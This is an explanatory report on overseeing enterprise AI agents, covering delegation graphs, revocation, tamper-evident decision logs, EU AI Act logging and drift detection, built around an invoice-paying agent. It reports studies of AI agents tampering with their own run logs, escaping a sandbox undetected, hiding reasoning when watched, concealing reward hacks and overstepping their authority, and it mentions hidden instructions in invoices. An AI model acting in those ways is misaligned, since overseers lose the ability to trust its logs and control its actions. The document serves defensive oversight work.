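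### What to monitor on the delegation graph

Many paths together form a delegation graph, whose nodes are people and agents and whose links are grants. Depth is the number of grants between a person and the agent that acts. Branching is the number of sub-agents to which one agent gives work. Both matter because together they multiply the number of sub-agents. If each agent starts three sub-agents, four generations produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 sub-agents for a single task.

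The invoice agent has a planned depth of two and a planned branching of two sub-agents per invoice. Somebody should investigate if it starts a third sub-agent, or if a sub-agent starts one of its own. Comparing planned links with actual ones is probably the most useful check. The inventory contains the plan, and the authorisation server records each token exchange. A link missing from the plan may be an error, an attack or an unregistered improvement. If nobody has used a planned link for three months, the company can probably remove that permission.

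Token exchanges don't reveal every connection between agents. A reporting agent that reads the invoice agent's notes depends on them but receives no authority from that agent. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj record such dependencies in the inventory. Software scans each agent's configuration files for declared dependencies, and a person reviews any link to an unregistered system. The scan misses undeclared dependencies, so a company also needs runtime records.

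### How one agent's failure spreads

The invoice agent grants authority to its document reader, and the reader's errors pass back to the invoice agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj model how these errors spread. An agent is downstream of another if it uses that agent's output, directly or through other agents. When an agent fails its behavioural tests, their system blocks everything downstream of it.

It also calculates a composite score to indicate how deeply each agent is caught up in the failure:

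composite score = own risk score + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

Suppose the document reader fails. The system blocks the record checker, which uses the document reader's output. The invoice agent uses the output of both. Its score rises by 20, from 21.6 to 41.6, and payments stop. A single failed agent anywhere upstream triggers the block, regardless of the added points.

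Loops complicate this because two agents that correct each other's work are each upstream of the other. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat each agent's pass through a loop as a separate node and limit the number of passes, so three agents with a limit of five passes become 15 nodes.

They tested the model on their 17 invented agents, with 15 links between them. When they made a trade execution agent fail, the system blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. This result was certain in advance, because they define blocking that way and prove that it reaches exactly the downstream agents. The simulation used synthetic data and ran no language models, so it checks the logic but gives no evidence about how often one agent's error harms another.

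The rule may also be too blunt for daily use. A reporting agent that only counts invoices would stop because the document reader had started to misread bank details. Conversely, a reader that passes its tests but gets 1% of amounts wrong adds nothing to the score of any agent that relies on it. A company could weight each link by how much damage an upstream error would do, but it would have to measure those weights.

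### Whether to forbid sub-delegation

Under the company's inventory, the document reader and record checker may not delegate further. This keeps delegation paths short enough for a person to review and leaves fewer agents that could misread something. Technical standards have long supported such limits. For example, RFC 2693, an older IETF specification for authorisation certificates, includes a setting that prohibits the holder from passing a permission on.

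Karp (2026) argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that these limits on delegation make systems less secure. Suppose you may query and update a database but may not delegate, and you want to run a query with a program you don't fully trust. The safe choice would be to give the program permission only to query. Since you can't, you may give it your own credential, which also lets it update the database in your name. If you can't share the credential, you can pass the program's requests through your own account. Either way, the log no longer shows whether you or the program acted.

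Setting a limit on delegation depth also requires knowing how everyone else works. A maximum of three steps may suit a business partner now but break its service when it adds a security check as a fourth. Karp would replace the block with a request, "Please do not delegate", and ask people who override it to give a reason. The log would then record the exceptions, and the company could learn from them.

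The argument is persuasive about people, though it rests on Karp's consulting experience, not measurements. It applies less well to agents. Karp expects most people to respect a polite request unless it stops them doing their job, but Bucci and colleagues, whose report Karp edited, warn that agents interpret restrictions loosely. A company can also make it harder for an agent than for an employee to share a credential, by keeping the credential in software that the model can't read, but stopping an agent from passing on another agent's requests is more difficult.

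A reasonable compromise is to forbid agents from delegating dangerous rights but let them delegate narrow, harmless ones. The record checker could let a helper read one supplier's file for a minute, as long as the authorisation server records the grant. Since the record checker can't pay, no helper can gain the right to pay through it, however long the chain of delegation. The invoice agent can pay, so it should not be able to pass that right on. With these limits in place, a long chain can trigger an alert instead of a refusal. A firm cap on the number of running sub-agents is still sensible, because it stops a runaway loop.

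### Revoking a parent's rights

If the company revokes the invoice agent's authority, it must also revoke everything that the agent granted to others. The record checker's right to read supplier files comes only from the invoice agent. If that right survived, the record checker would have access for which nobody on the path was still responsible. An attacker who hijacked the invoice agent could then have it start a sub-agent, which would keep its access even after staff discovered the attack and revoked the invoice agent's authority.

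The intersection gives the same answer, since one empty grant makes the whole intersection empty. Software has to apply the rule, however, and a service that accepts a revoked token until it expires will also go on accepting the sub-agents' tokens. There are several ways to deal with this:

- The service can ask the authorisation server about the whole path before each action. This takes effect at once, but work stops if the server is down.
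- The server can publish a list of revoked grants. Bucci and colleagues note that it can drop each entry once the grant would have expired anyway.
- The server can make every child's token expire no later than its parent's. Without this rule, and with tokens that last an hour, a sub-agent created at minute 59 could keep its access until minute 119 and pass it on at minute 118 until minute 178.

For the invoice agent, it would make sense to check the whole delegation path before every payment and to rely on five-minute tokens for lookups. Revoking an agent's authority should affect only that agent and those below it, so that staff can cut off a faulty record checker without stopping the agent that started it.

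Cascading revocation can also stop legitimate work. If the clerk resigns and the company closes the clerk's account, the invoice agent and its sub-agents lose their authority that day. It is better for another authorised employee to issue a new grant before the clerk leaves than to exempt the agent, which would then be paying bills on the authority of someone who no longer works there. Staff can arrange the new grant in time only if they can look up every path that starts with that clerk.

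## What should a decision log record, and what can it prove?

The delegation path shows that the clerk allowed the invoice agent to pay bills of up to $1,000. If a supplier reports being paid $600 twice for the same work, the finance manager needs to know more, such as what the agent read, what it checked and whether any rule should have stopped the second payment. How much the manager can find out depends on what the company's software recorded at the time.

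### Application logs, traces and decision logs

Most business software already keeps an application log, which lists events such as "09:14:22 payment 600.00 accepted". This log would show that both payments went out, but not which PDF prompted each one.

A trace links the steps of one task. It records each step as a span, with a start time, an end time and a pointer to the step that caused it. An engineer could see from the trace that the agent started a document reader, looked up an order and then paid. Engineers mostly use traces to find slow or broken steps, and a quick payment looks normal in a trace even if it was wrong.

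A company can build a decision log on top of its traces, since both cover the same steps. The log adds what an auditor would ask about: on whose authority the agent acted, what else it could have done, which rules the software applied, and who, if anyone, approved the action.

### Where to capture events

Adding recording code to a program is called instrumentation. The invoice agent has four places for it:

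1. At the model call, the software that runs the agent records the model version, the text it sent and the reply, including any tool call that the model requested.
2. At the tool call, the same software records the tool's name, the inputs and the result.
3. At the enforcement point, separate software records the call it received, the rule it applied and whether it allowed, blocked or escalated the call.
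4. In the target system, the payment service or the bank records what happened to the money.

These records are worth comparing. A payment that appears at the bank but not at the enforcement point must have taken another route. If the enforcement point allowed a payment that the bank has not confirmed, the payment may only have timed out, and an agent that retries it can pay twice.

All four have to share one identifier. When an invoice arrives, the software that starts the task generates a random trace identifier. Every span includes the trace identifier, its own identifier and its parent span's identifier. The invoice agent's software passes the trace identifier to the document reader and the record checker with their instructions, and to the payment service with each request. Staff can then find every step by all three agents with a single search, and use the parent identifiers to put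 the steps in order. The spans should also include the identifiers of the tokens on the delegation path, so that staff can match each step to a grant.

The link breaks wherever a system drops the identifier. A bank probably won't store a customer's trace identifier, but payments have a reference field that can hold a short code. If the company sends its payments in one batch at 5 p.m., the batch belongs to hundreds of traces, so its record has to list them all.

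### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces, logs and measurements, so that products from different makers can exchange them. Its conventions for generative AI assign standard names to the facts a span may contain. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. A span can include the agent's identifier, name and version, the model, the number of tokens and the conversation's identifier.

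The conventions have grown quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 covered the Model Context Protocol, and 1.41 added an operation for invoking a whole workflow. The project also abandoned an earlier design that recorded each message as a separate event, because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search.

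These conventions are not yet a stable standard. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of August 21. Field names can still change. Version 1.37, for example, replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", but OpenTelemetry tells existing software on version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old format unless the operator opts in to the new one. The document reader and the record checker could therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name would miss the other. Wang recommends adopting the conventions while tracking their versions, which seems right. The company can store the version number with each record and translate old names when records arrive.

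Recording the text of messages and instructions is opt-in, so by default a decision log may show that the agent read an invoice but not the invoice's contents. The agent conventions also have no standard field for the person who granted the authority, the permitted level or an approval, so the company has to add these fields itself.

Instrumenting each new agent framework also takes work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the steps: finding places to attach the recording code, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this while engineers review the plan and the finished code.

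### The record of one payment

Here is how the log might describe the second, mistaken payment of $600:

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entries 48,211 to 48,213; December 1, 2026, 09:14:21 to 09:14:22 | Log store |
| Trace | 7f3ac2, shared with both sub-agents | Agent software |
| Agent | fin-invoice-01; instructions version 14; dated model version | Agent software |
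| Authority | Clerk's grant to the agent: payments up to $1,000, expires 10:00 | Enforcement point, from the token |
| Task | Process invoice 20731 | Agent software |
| Evidence used | Stored copy of the PDF; extracted amount and order number; order 55120 | Agent software |
| Options available | Pay, hold, send to a clerk | Agent software |
| Action requested | Pay $600 to the supplier's account on file | Enforcement point |
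| Checks | Under $1,000: yes. Order has at least $600 unpaid: yes. Invoice number already paid: no | Enforcement point |
| Decision | Allowed at the Conditional level, rule set 9 | Enforcement point |
| Approval | None required | Enforcement point |
| Stated reason | "Amount and order match. No earlier payment found." | Model |
| Outcome | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | Payment service |
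| Fingerprints | One for each entry, calculated from its contents and the previous fingerprint | Log store |

The checks explain the mistake. The order was for $1,800 and still had $1,200 unpaid after the first payment, so the second payment was within the remaining balance. The duplicate check compared only invoice numbers, and the supplier had used a new one. The finance manager can now ask the engineer to make the check also compare order numbers, amounts and dates, and to search the log for other payments that passed in the same way.

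The record has three entries because the bank's answer arrives after the decision, and nobody should edit an earlier entry to add it. If the action had needed approval, the log should also have recorded who approved it, when, and what information was on their screen. A manager who approved a change of bank details without seeing the old account number made a different mistake from one who saw both numbers and didn't compare them.

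"Options available" lists only the actions the software offered. A model can write that it considered asking the supplier and decided against it, but nobody can verify that claim, so it belongs with the stated reason.

### Protecting the log from later changes

The agent should not be able to write to the log store, or it could remove the evidence of its own mistakes. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. The agents' written reasoning was still transparent in those cases, and the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

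The log store should accept new entries but no edits or deletions, and it should run under an account that neither the agent nor its maintainers can use. The agent software still supplies some fields. An agent that can run commands on the same machine might alter those fields before they are sent, so entries from the enforcement point and the payment service are stronger evidence.

A hash chain makes later edits visible. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. The store calculates the fingerprint *h* of each entry *r* from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

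hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. Suppose somebody changes an amount in entry 48,213 of a 50,000-entry log. That entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If they recalculate the fingerprint, entry 48,214 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A computer can recalculate all 1,788 fingerprints in less than a second, so the chain gives little protection if the culprit controls the whole store. The usual remedy is to send the latest fingerprint elsewhere, for example to the company's auditor every hour. Changing any entry logged before the last copy was sent then produces a mismatch, but changes to newer entries, including deletion of the last few, can still go unnoticed.

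A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. If the agent software never reports a payment, the next entry follows the previous one and every fingerprint is correct. An entry that was false when it was written also passes. Numbering events at the source helps to find entries lost on the way to the store, but a program that skips an event won't number it either.

Finding such omissions requires a second record kept by someone else. If the bank statement lists 2,000 payments by the agent and the log lists 1,999, the log is missing one. This works well for payments because the bank has its own reasons to count them. It is harder to check what the agent read. If the supplier database keeps no access log, nothing outside the agent software will show that the agent opened a file.

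### Actions and stated reasons

Staff can check a payment against the bank's records, but they have no independent record of why a model chose to pay. The stated reason may come from the model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a task) or from an explanation it gives afterwards. Some providers show customers only a summary of the chain of thought.

Several recent studies concern how much this text reveals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), of December 2, found that several properties that help people to oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the accompanying technical report, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技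 gives the designs and figures of three experiments:

- Reasoning without writing: researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out the steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes.
- Control over the text: researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still found it hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
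- Escape from a sandbox: researchers told models to get out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried. For earlier models the figure was under 15%.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The experiment measured what a model can do when told to, not how often it would do so at work.

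The mathematics result probably matters more for the finance department. Matching an invoice to an order is much easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a capable model may not need to write anything down. Other factors may therefore have affected the decision even if the log gives only a short or bland reason. Models may also write with a reader in mind. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they learned they were being monitored.

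Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways to get a good score without doing the task properly) also affected the model's reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that relied only on the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

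Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But it was one small run, and counting words is a crude measure of honesty.

There is some reason to expect the problem to grow. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training methods affect the same two abilities that AISI measured. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models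 will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Stated reasons are still worth keeping. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. If the invoice agent writes that it is splitting a bill to stay under $1,000, someone should review the payment immediately, and an investigator can use the text to decide which lookups to check first. An innocent explanation deserves much less weight than an admission. The company should rely on the database's record to confirm that the agent searched for an earlier payment, because the agent can write "No earlier payment found" without searching. It should not release a payment just because the explanation sounds sensible, or present the explanation to an auditor as proof that the agent followed a rule.

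The department's engineers should also avoid repeatedly rewriting the agent's instructions until its explanations stop triggering alerts. This could repeat Google's result on a smaller scale, changing the explanations without changing the behaviour. It is safer to judge each new version by its payments.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the logging requirement probably doesn't cover the invoice agent.

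| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

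A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial regulation already requires.

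Article 12 mostly specifies what logs are for rather than which fields they must contain. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or a record of the model's reasoning, so a company could comply and still be unable to explain a particular decision.

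These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on in May 2026, postpones them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. An agent that gets new models and tools every few months may soon meet that condition.

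### How much to keep

A full log of the invoice agent would be useful because nobody can predict which details will matter, but it would also contain suppliers' bank details, their staff's names and a fairly complete account of the clerk's working day. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A hash chain complicates deletion, because removing an entry breaks the chain.

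The company can resolve the conflict by storing sensitive content separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain, which still verifies after staff delete the content. But a bare fingerprint of a bank account number is not safe, because someone could calculate the fingerprints of all possible account numbers and look for a match. The software should add a long random value to the content before calculating the fingerprint, and staff should delete that value together with the content.

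Passwords and tokens should never reach the log. A filter can replace anything that looks like a credential and keep only the token's identifier, but it will miss a password that a supplier typed into an email, so the company also has to restrict which people and models can read the full text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that companies now commonly use one model to monitor another. If a fraudster hid an instruction in an invoice, the log will contain it, and it could mislead the second model too.

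Storage is cheap for short tasks but adds up for long ones, because the agent software usually sends the model the whole history again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the inputs total:

k × n(n + 1) / 2

If the log repeats all earlier messages at every step, a task with 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each produces 20.1 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes of text. Storing each message once and using references for the repeats takes less than 1 megabyte. At 1 megabyte per invoice, the invoice agent produces about 2 gigabytes of logs a month, which costs very little to store. Nearly every invoice also ends in a payment, so the department may as well keep all the logs in full for as long as its privacy rules allow.

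Sampling makes more sense for the company's help desk agent. Suppose it handles 100,000 requests a month, most of them simple questions. Sampling by risk could look like this:

| Event | Short decision record | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Change to an account or permission | Always | Always |
| Blocked call, error or escalation | Always | Always |
| Answer that uses personal data | Always | 20% at random |
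| Answer from public help pages | Always | 5% at random |

The short record shows that the event took place, so sampling removes detail without creating gaps. But it makes rare faults harder to study. If a fault affects ten answers from the help pages, the chance that a 5% sample contains the full text of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it affects 100, the chance is over 99%.

The software should usually choose what to keep after a task ends, because errors and account changes can't be known at the start. OpenTelemetry lists the facts that should be available for sampling decisions at the start of a span, such as the type of operation, the provider and the model, but none of them indicates how much harm an action could do. Choosing at the end requires the software to hold the full text of every task for a short time, then keep or drop a parent agent's text together with that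 of its sub-agents. The software must also record the sampling rate. If the rate for help-page answers rose from 5% to 20% and nobody recorded the change, a count of stored conversations would make the agent appear four times as busy.

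## How can drift in an agent's behaviour be measured?

Suppose the invoice agent's log for an ordinary month contains 8,000 tool calls, not counting notes. Of these, 70% read something, 25% make a payment and 5% request a change to a supplier's record. Most of the 400 change requests concern addresses and contact names, and about ten concern bank details. A few months later, reads have fallen to 60% of calls, payments are still 25%, and change requests have risen to 15%. The agent has stayed within its permissions, but the share of change requests has tripled, and the finance manager should find out why.

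### Drift and its lookalikes

The rise may be behavioural drift, an unauthorised change from the agent's recorded baseline, but the same figures could have other explanations:

- Random variation: a language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same invoice can lead to different tool calls on different days.
- Changed inputs: if a large supplier group moves offices, the agent should request more address changes.
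- An announced model update: behaviour changes on a known date, after the company has had a chance to test the new version. The company needs a new baseline, not an investigation.
- A sudden compromise: an instruction hidden in an invoice takes over the agent within a single task. Staff have to stop it at once, without waiting for a trend.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" in a different sense, to mean that an agent oversteps its authority during a single task because extra access looks useful. The study gave 13 models tasks with a permitted route and an unauthorised shortcut, for 25,207 runs in total. The models that were best at the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, although 86% of the tasks had at least one recorded run that succeeded without overstepping. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so these rates don't show how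 often agents overstep in actual use. But they do show that an agent may exceed its authority from its first day, in which case a baseline taken from its early behaviour would include this overstepping as normal behaviour.

### Where drift comes from

The model can change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 live model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first piece of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the service has not changed, so the researchers compared each 24 hours with the previous 24 and reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

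The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. OpenAI's 19 services had none, and 34 of the 37 affected models with downloadable weights. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The check costs about 14 cents a year per service, but it works only on services that return the necessary probabilities, which are 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The check also can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware.

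This can happen even when the provider isn't hiding anything. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that ordinary operations can change the configuration behind a model name without changing the name. The dated model version in the company's inventory is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent is running than it seems.

The company can also cause drift itself. If an engineer adds "watch for outdated addresses" to the agent's instructions, the agent will make more record-change requests, and the finance manager may never hear about the edit. To catch such edits, Narayanan and Nagaraj compare a fingerprint of the running instructions with the registered one, at every call for the riskiest agents and daily for agents in the invoice agent's tier.

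Memory is a subtler cause of drift because it grows through normal use. The invoice agent may note that one supplier's address was out of date and then start to doubt the addresses of similar suppliers. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models in long coding sessions lose some of the helpful-assistant manner their developers trained into them. Shortening the conversation did not reliably restore that manner, but inserting a single "anchor" exchange did. The comparison between models rests mainly on one session and concerns their manner more than their actions, so it is weak evidence about an agent that pays bills.

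The remaining causes lie outside the agent. The order database might start storing addresses in a new format, or a new version of the document reader might misread postcodes. The invoice agent would then find mismatches everywhere and ask to correct them, even though its model, instructions and memory had not changed.

### Setting a baseline

A baseline should describe how the approved version behaved during a period that its owner considers normal. For the invoice agent, the six weeks in which a clerk approved every payment would be a good choice, because they include at least one month-end and somebody was checking the results. Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 200 runs for an agent in this tier, covering both routine and unusual cases, and people must mark at least 10% of the runs as acceptable.

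Shorter baselines are risky because they can miss infrequent but normal behaviour. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses an agent's first 20 interactions as its baseline. If 5% of calls are record-change requests, there is a 36% chance that 20 calls contain none (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and every later request would then look like new behaviour.

The baseline should stay fixed until somebody approves a new one. If software compares each month only with the month before, the share of record-change requests could rise from 5% to 10% by one percentage point a month without any month looking unusual. Comparing similar periods, such as one month-end with another, also helps, as does counting actions per invoice so that a busy week doesn't look like drift.

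### What to measure

| Measure | Possible baseline for the invoice agent | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tool calls | 70% reads, 25% payments, 5% record-change requests | The agent is doing the job differently, or the job has changed |
| Action rate | Four calls per invoice | Repeated attempts, a loop or harder invoices |
| Requests for new permissions | None in a normal month | The task has outgrown the agent's tools, or someone is steering it |
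| Delegation depth | Two grants | A sub-agent has started its own helper |
| Errors and escalations | 1% of payments wrong; 5% of invoices sent to a clerk | Harder inputs if both rise; overconfidence if escalations fall and errors rise |
| Score on fixed test tasks | 190 of 200 old invoices correct | The model, instructions, tools or memory have changed |

An agent's behaviour can vary from run to run even when nothing is wrong. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with simulated tools. Across repeats, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 for consistency and the inputs to the tools scored 0.69, where 1 means identical. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

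The agents got 90.2% of runs right when the order of tools was stable and 61.2% when it was not. Vague tasks may explain part of that gap, since they made the agents less consistent and were probably harder too. Variation in the inputs had no clear link with failure, but that may not be true of an input like the account number on a payment. The finance department can therefore ignore wording and compare which tools the agent uses, their order, and the few inputs that could cause harm. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) also selects the inputs that matter for security and compares their values between runs.

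Test tasks are useful because the invoices stay the same, so a change in the results must come from something else. Each weekend, software could run the agent on 200 old invoices with known outcomes, using a dummy payment tool. The department also needs to know how small a change this test can detect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) has each version of a model answer every question twice, which shows how much two results can differ when nothing has changed. The smallest change that such a test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors.

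If the invoice agent gets 95% of test invoices right, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 2.2 points:

√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.022

The test will reliably catch a fall of about 6 points but may miss a smaller one. Detecting a 3-point fall takes 800 invoices. Reusing the same invoices in each run makes the test somewhat more sensitive, because their difficulty doesn't change between runs.

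Kaplan also created drift deliberately, by training two small open models on medical advice in which a known share of the answers was subtly harmful. After training on data that was three-quarters harmful, one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, showed no detectable change on questions about seeking extra resources or access when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, some of the component scores changed but the overall score did not.

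These results came from chat questions and a deliberately extreme form of training, so their sizes won't carry over to an invoice agent, but the practical advice still applies. The department should test with the live agent's reasoning setting, repeat the tests if someone turns reasoning down to save money, and look at each measure separately.

### The population stability index

Banks have long needed to know whether their current borrowers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. Many use the population stability index (PSI), which turns a change in a mix into one number. If *b* is a category's share in the baseline and *a* is its share now:

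PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a / b)

| Tool call | Baseline | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 70% | 60% | −0.10 × ln(0.60 / 0.70) = 0.015 |
| Payments | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Record-change requests | 5% | 15% | 0.10 × ln(0.15 / 0.05) = 0.110 |
| Total | | | 0.125 |

By the usual rule, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and a higher one indicates a substantial change. The invoice agent's PSI of 0.125 falls in the middle range. These thresholds are conventions, and nobody derived them for agents. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who did not connect them to any defined size of shift or to the sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports similar criticism from other statisticians.

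The meaning of a PSI value depends heavily on sample size. If nothing has changed and the *n* calls are independent, *n* × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories. With three categories, *n* × PSI exceeds 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time. A PSI of 0.125 from 40 calls gives 5.0, which could easily be chance. The same PSI from 8,000 calls gives 1,000, which is too large to be chance, even though calls about the same invoice are not independent.

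Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 from an unchanged population with ten categories, and the PSI still reached 0.25 in about 24% of them. An agent that makes few calls could therefore trigger the strongest warning by chance.

A fixed threshold can also be too lax. If record-change requests doubled from 5% to 10% of calls and reads fell to 65%, the PSI would be only 0.038. The conventional rule would call for no action, although the finance manager would want to know about 400 extra requests a month. The formula weighs each category by its share of calls and does not account for how much harm those calls can do.

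Potgieter and colleagues suggest asking instead whether any category has moved by more than an amount the organisation chose in advance. For the invoice agent, "no more than 3 points for record-change requests" would be easier to defend than "PSI below 0.1". A tool the agent never used in the baseline needs its own alert, because a baseline share of zero makes the PSI formula divide by zero.

### Detecting slow change

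The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they are too large to ignore. E. S. Page published it in 1954, and Chauvin and colleagues mention it as an option for monitoring model services. Each day the software updates a running total, *S*:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − (m + k))

Here *x* is the day's count, *m* is the baseline average and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The software raises an alert when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*.

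The invoice agent normally makes about 20 record-change requests a working day, so let *m* be 20, and let *k* be 2 and *h* be 20. Suppose the daily number rises by one each week, to 21 in the first week, 22 in the second and so on. Without random variation, *S* stays at zero for two weeks, reaches 5 at the end of the third week and 15 at the end of the fourth, and passes 20 on the second day of the fifth, when the agent is making 25 requests a day. A rule that checked each day separately would need a threshold of about 34 to avoid frequent false alarms, so it would probably not have raised an alarm by then.

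A lower *h* would catch the rise sooner but cause more false alarms. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to a statistics program, recommends judging a chart by its average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. If requests arrive independently, the settings above give a false alarm roughly once a year.

### Too many alarms and one missed fraud

One false alarm a year is tolerable for one measure of one agent. A company with 50 agents and ten daily measures for each has 500 readings a day. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that means five false alarms every day:

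50 × 10 × 0.01 = 5

If a company takes 500 readings a day and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a day without a false alarm would be rare (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%). If one agent a month really drifted, staff would investigate about 100 false alarms for each real one, and they would probably stop investigating carefully long before they reached it. To get one false alarm a week, the company would need a false-alarm rate of 0.04% per reading, and the stricter thresholds would miss more small changes.

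Narayanan and Nagaraj make each alarm less disruptive instead. When their drift score is above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews a sample of recent runs while the agent keeps working. The system takes the agent offline only if the score exceeds that range or the warning stays open too long (five days for the invoice agent's tier). This seems sensible for most measures, though a first use of an unfamiliar tool should not wait five days.

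Better thresholds don't help detect a single serious event. Suppose a fraudster gets the agent to request one false change of bank details. The month's record-change requests go from 400 to 401, and their share of calls rises from 5.00% to 5.01%. The PSI is about 0.0000003. If the change goes through, the diverted payments still count as ordinary payments, so they don't change the mix of calls. Drift measures detect patterns, so a company also needs approval gates and limits for actions that can do serious damage even if taken only once.

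### What studies of agent drift have found

The drift score that Narayanan and Nagaraj use comes from the agent's written reasoning. Software converts the text of each run into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the vectors from the approved runs. It then compares that average, **g**, with the average of the latest 100 live runs, **p**:

D = 1 − cos(**g**, **p**)

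A score of 0 means the two averages point the same way. To set the threshold, the software repeatedly draws samples from the approved runs and measures how far apart their averages are by chance. The samples have to be the same sizes as those used in live monitoring. When Narayanan and Nagaraj compared two halves of the approved set instead, the threshold was so tight that it flagged about 90% of healthy agents in the top tier.

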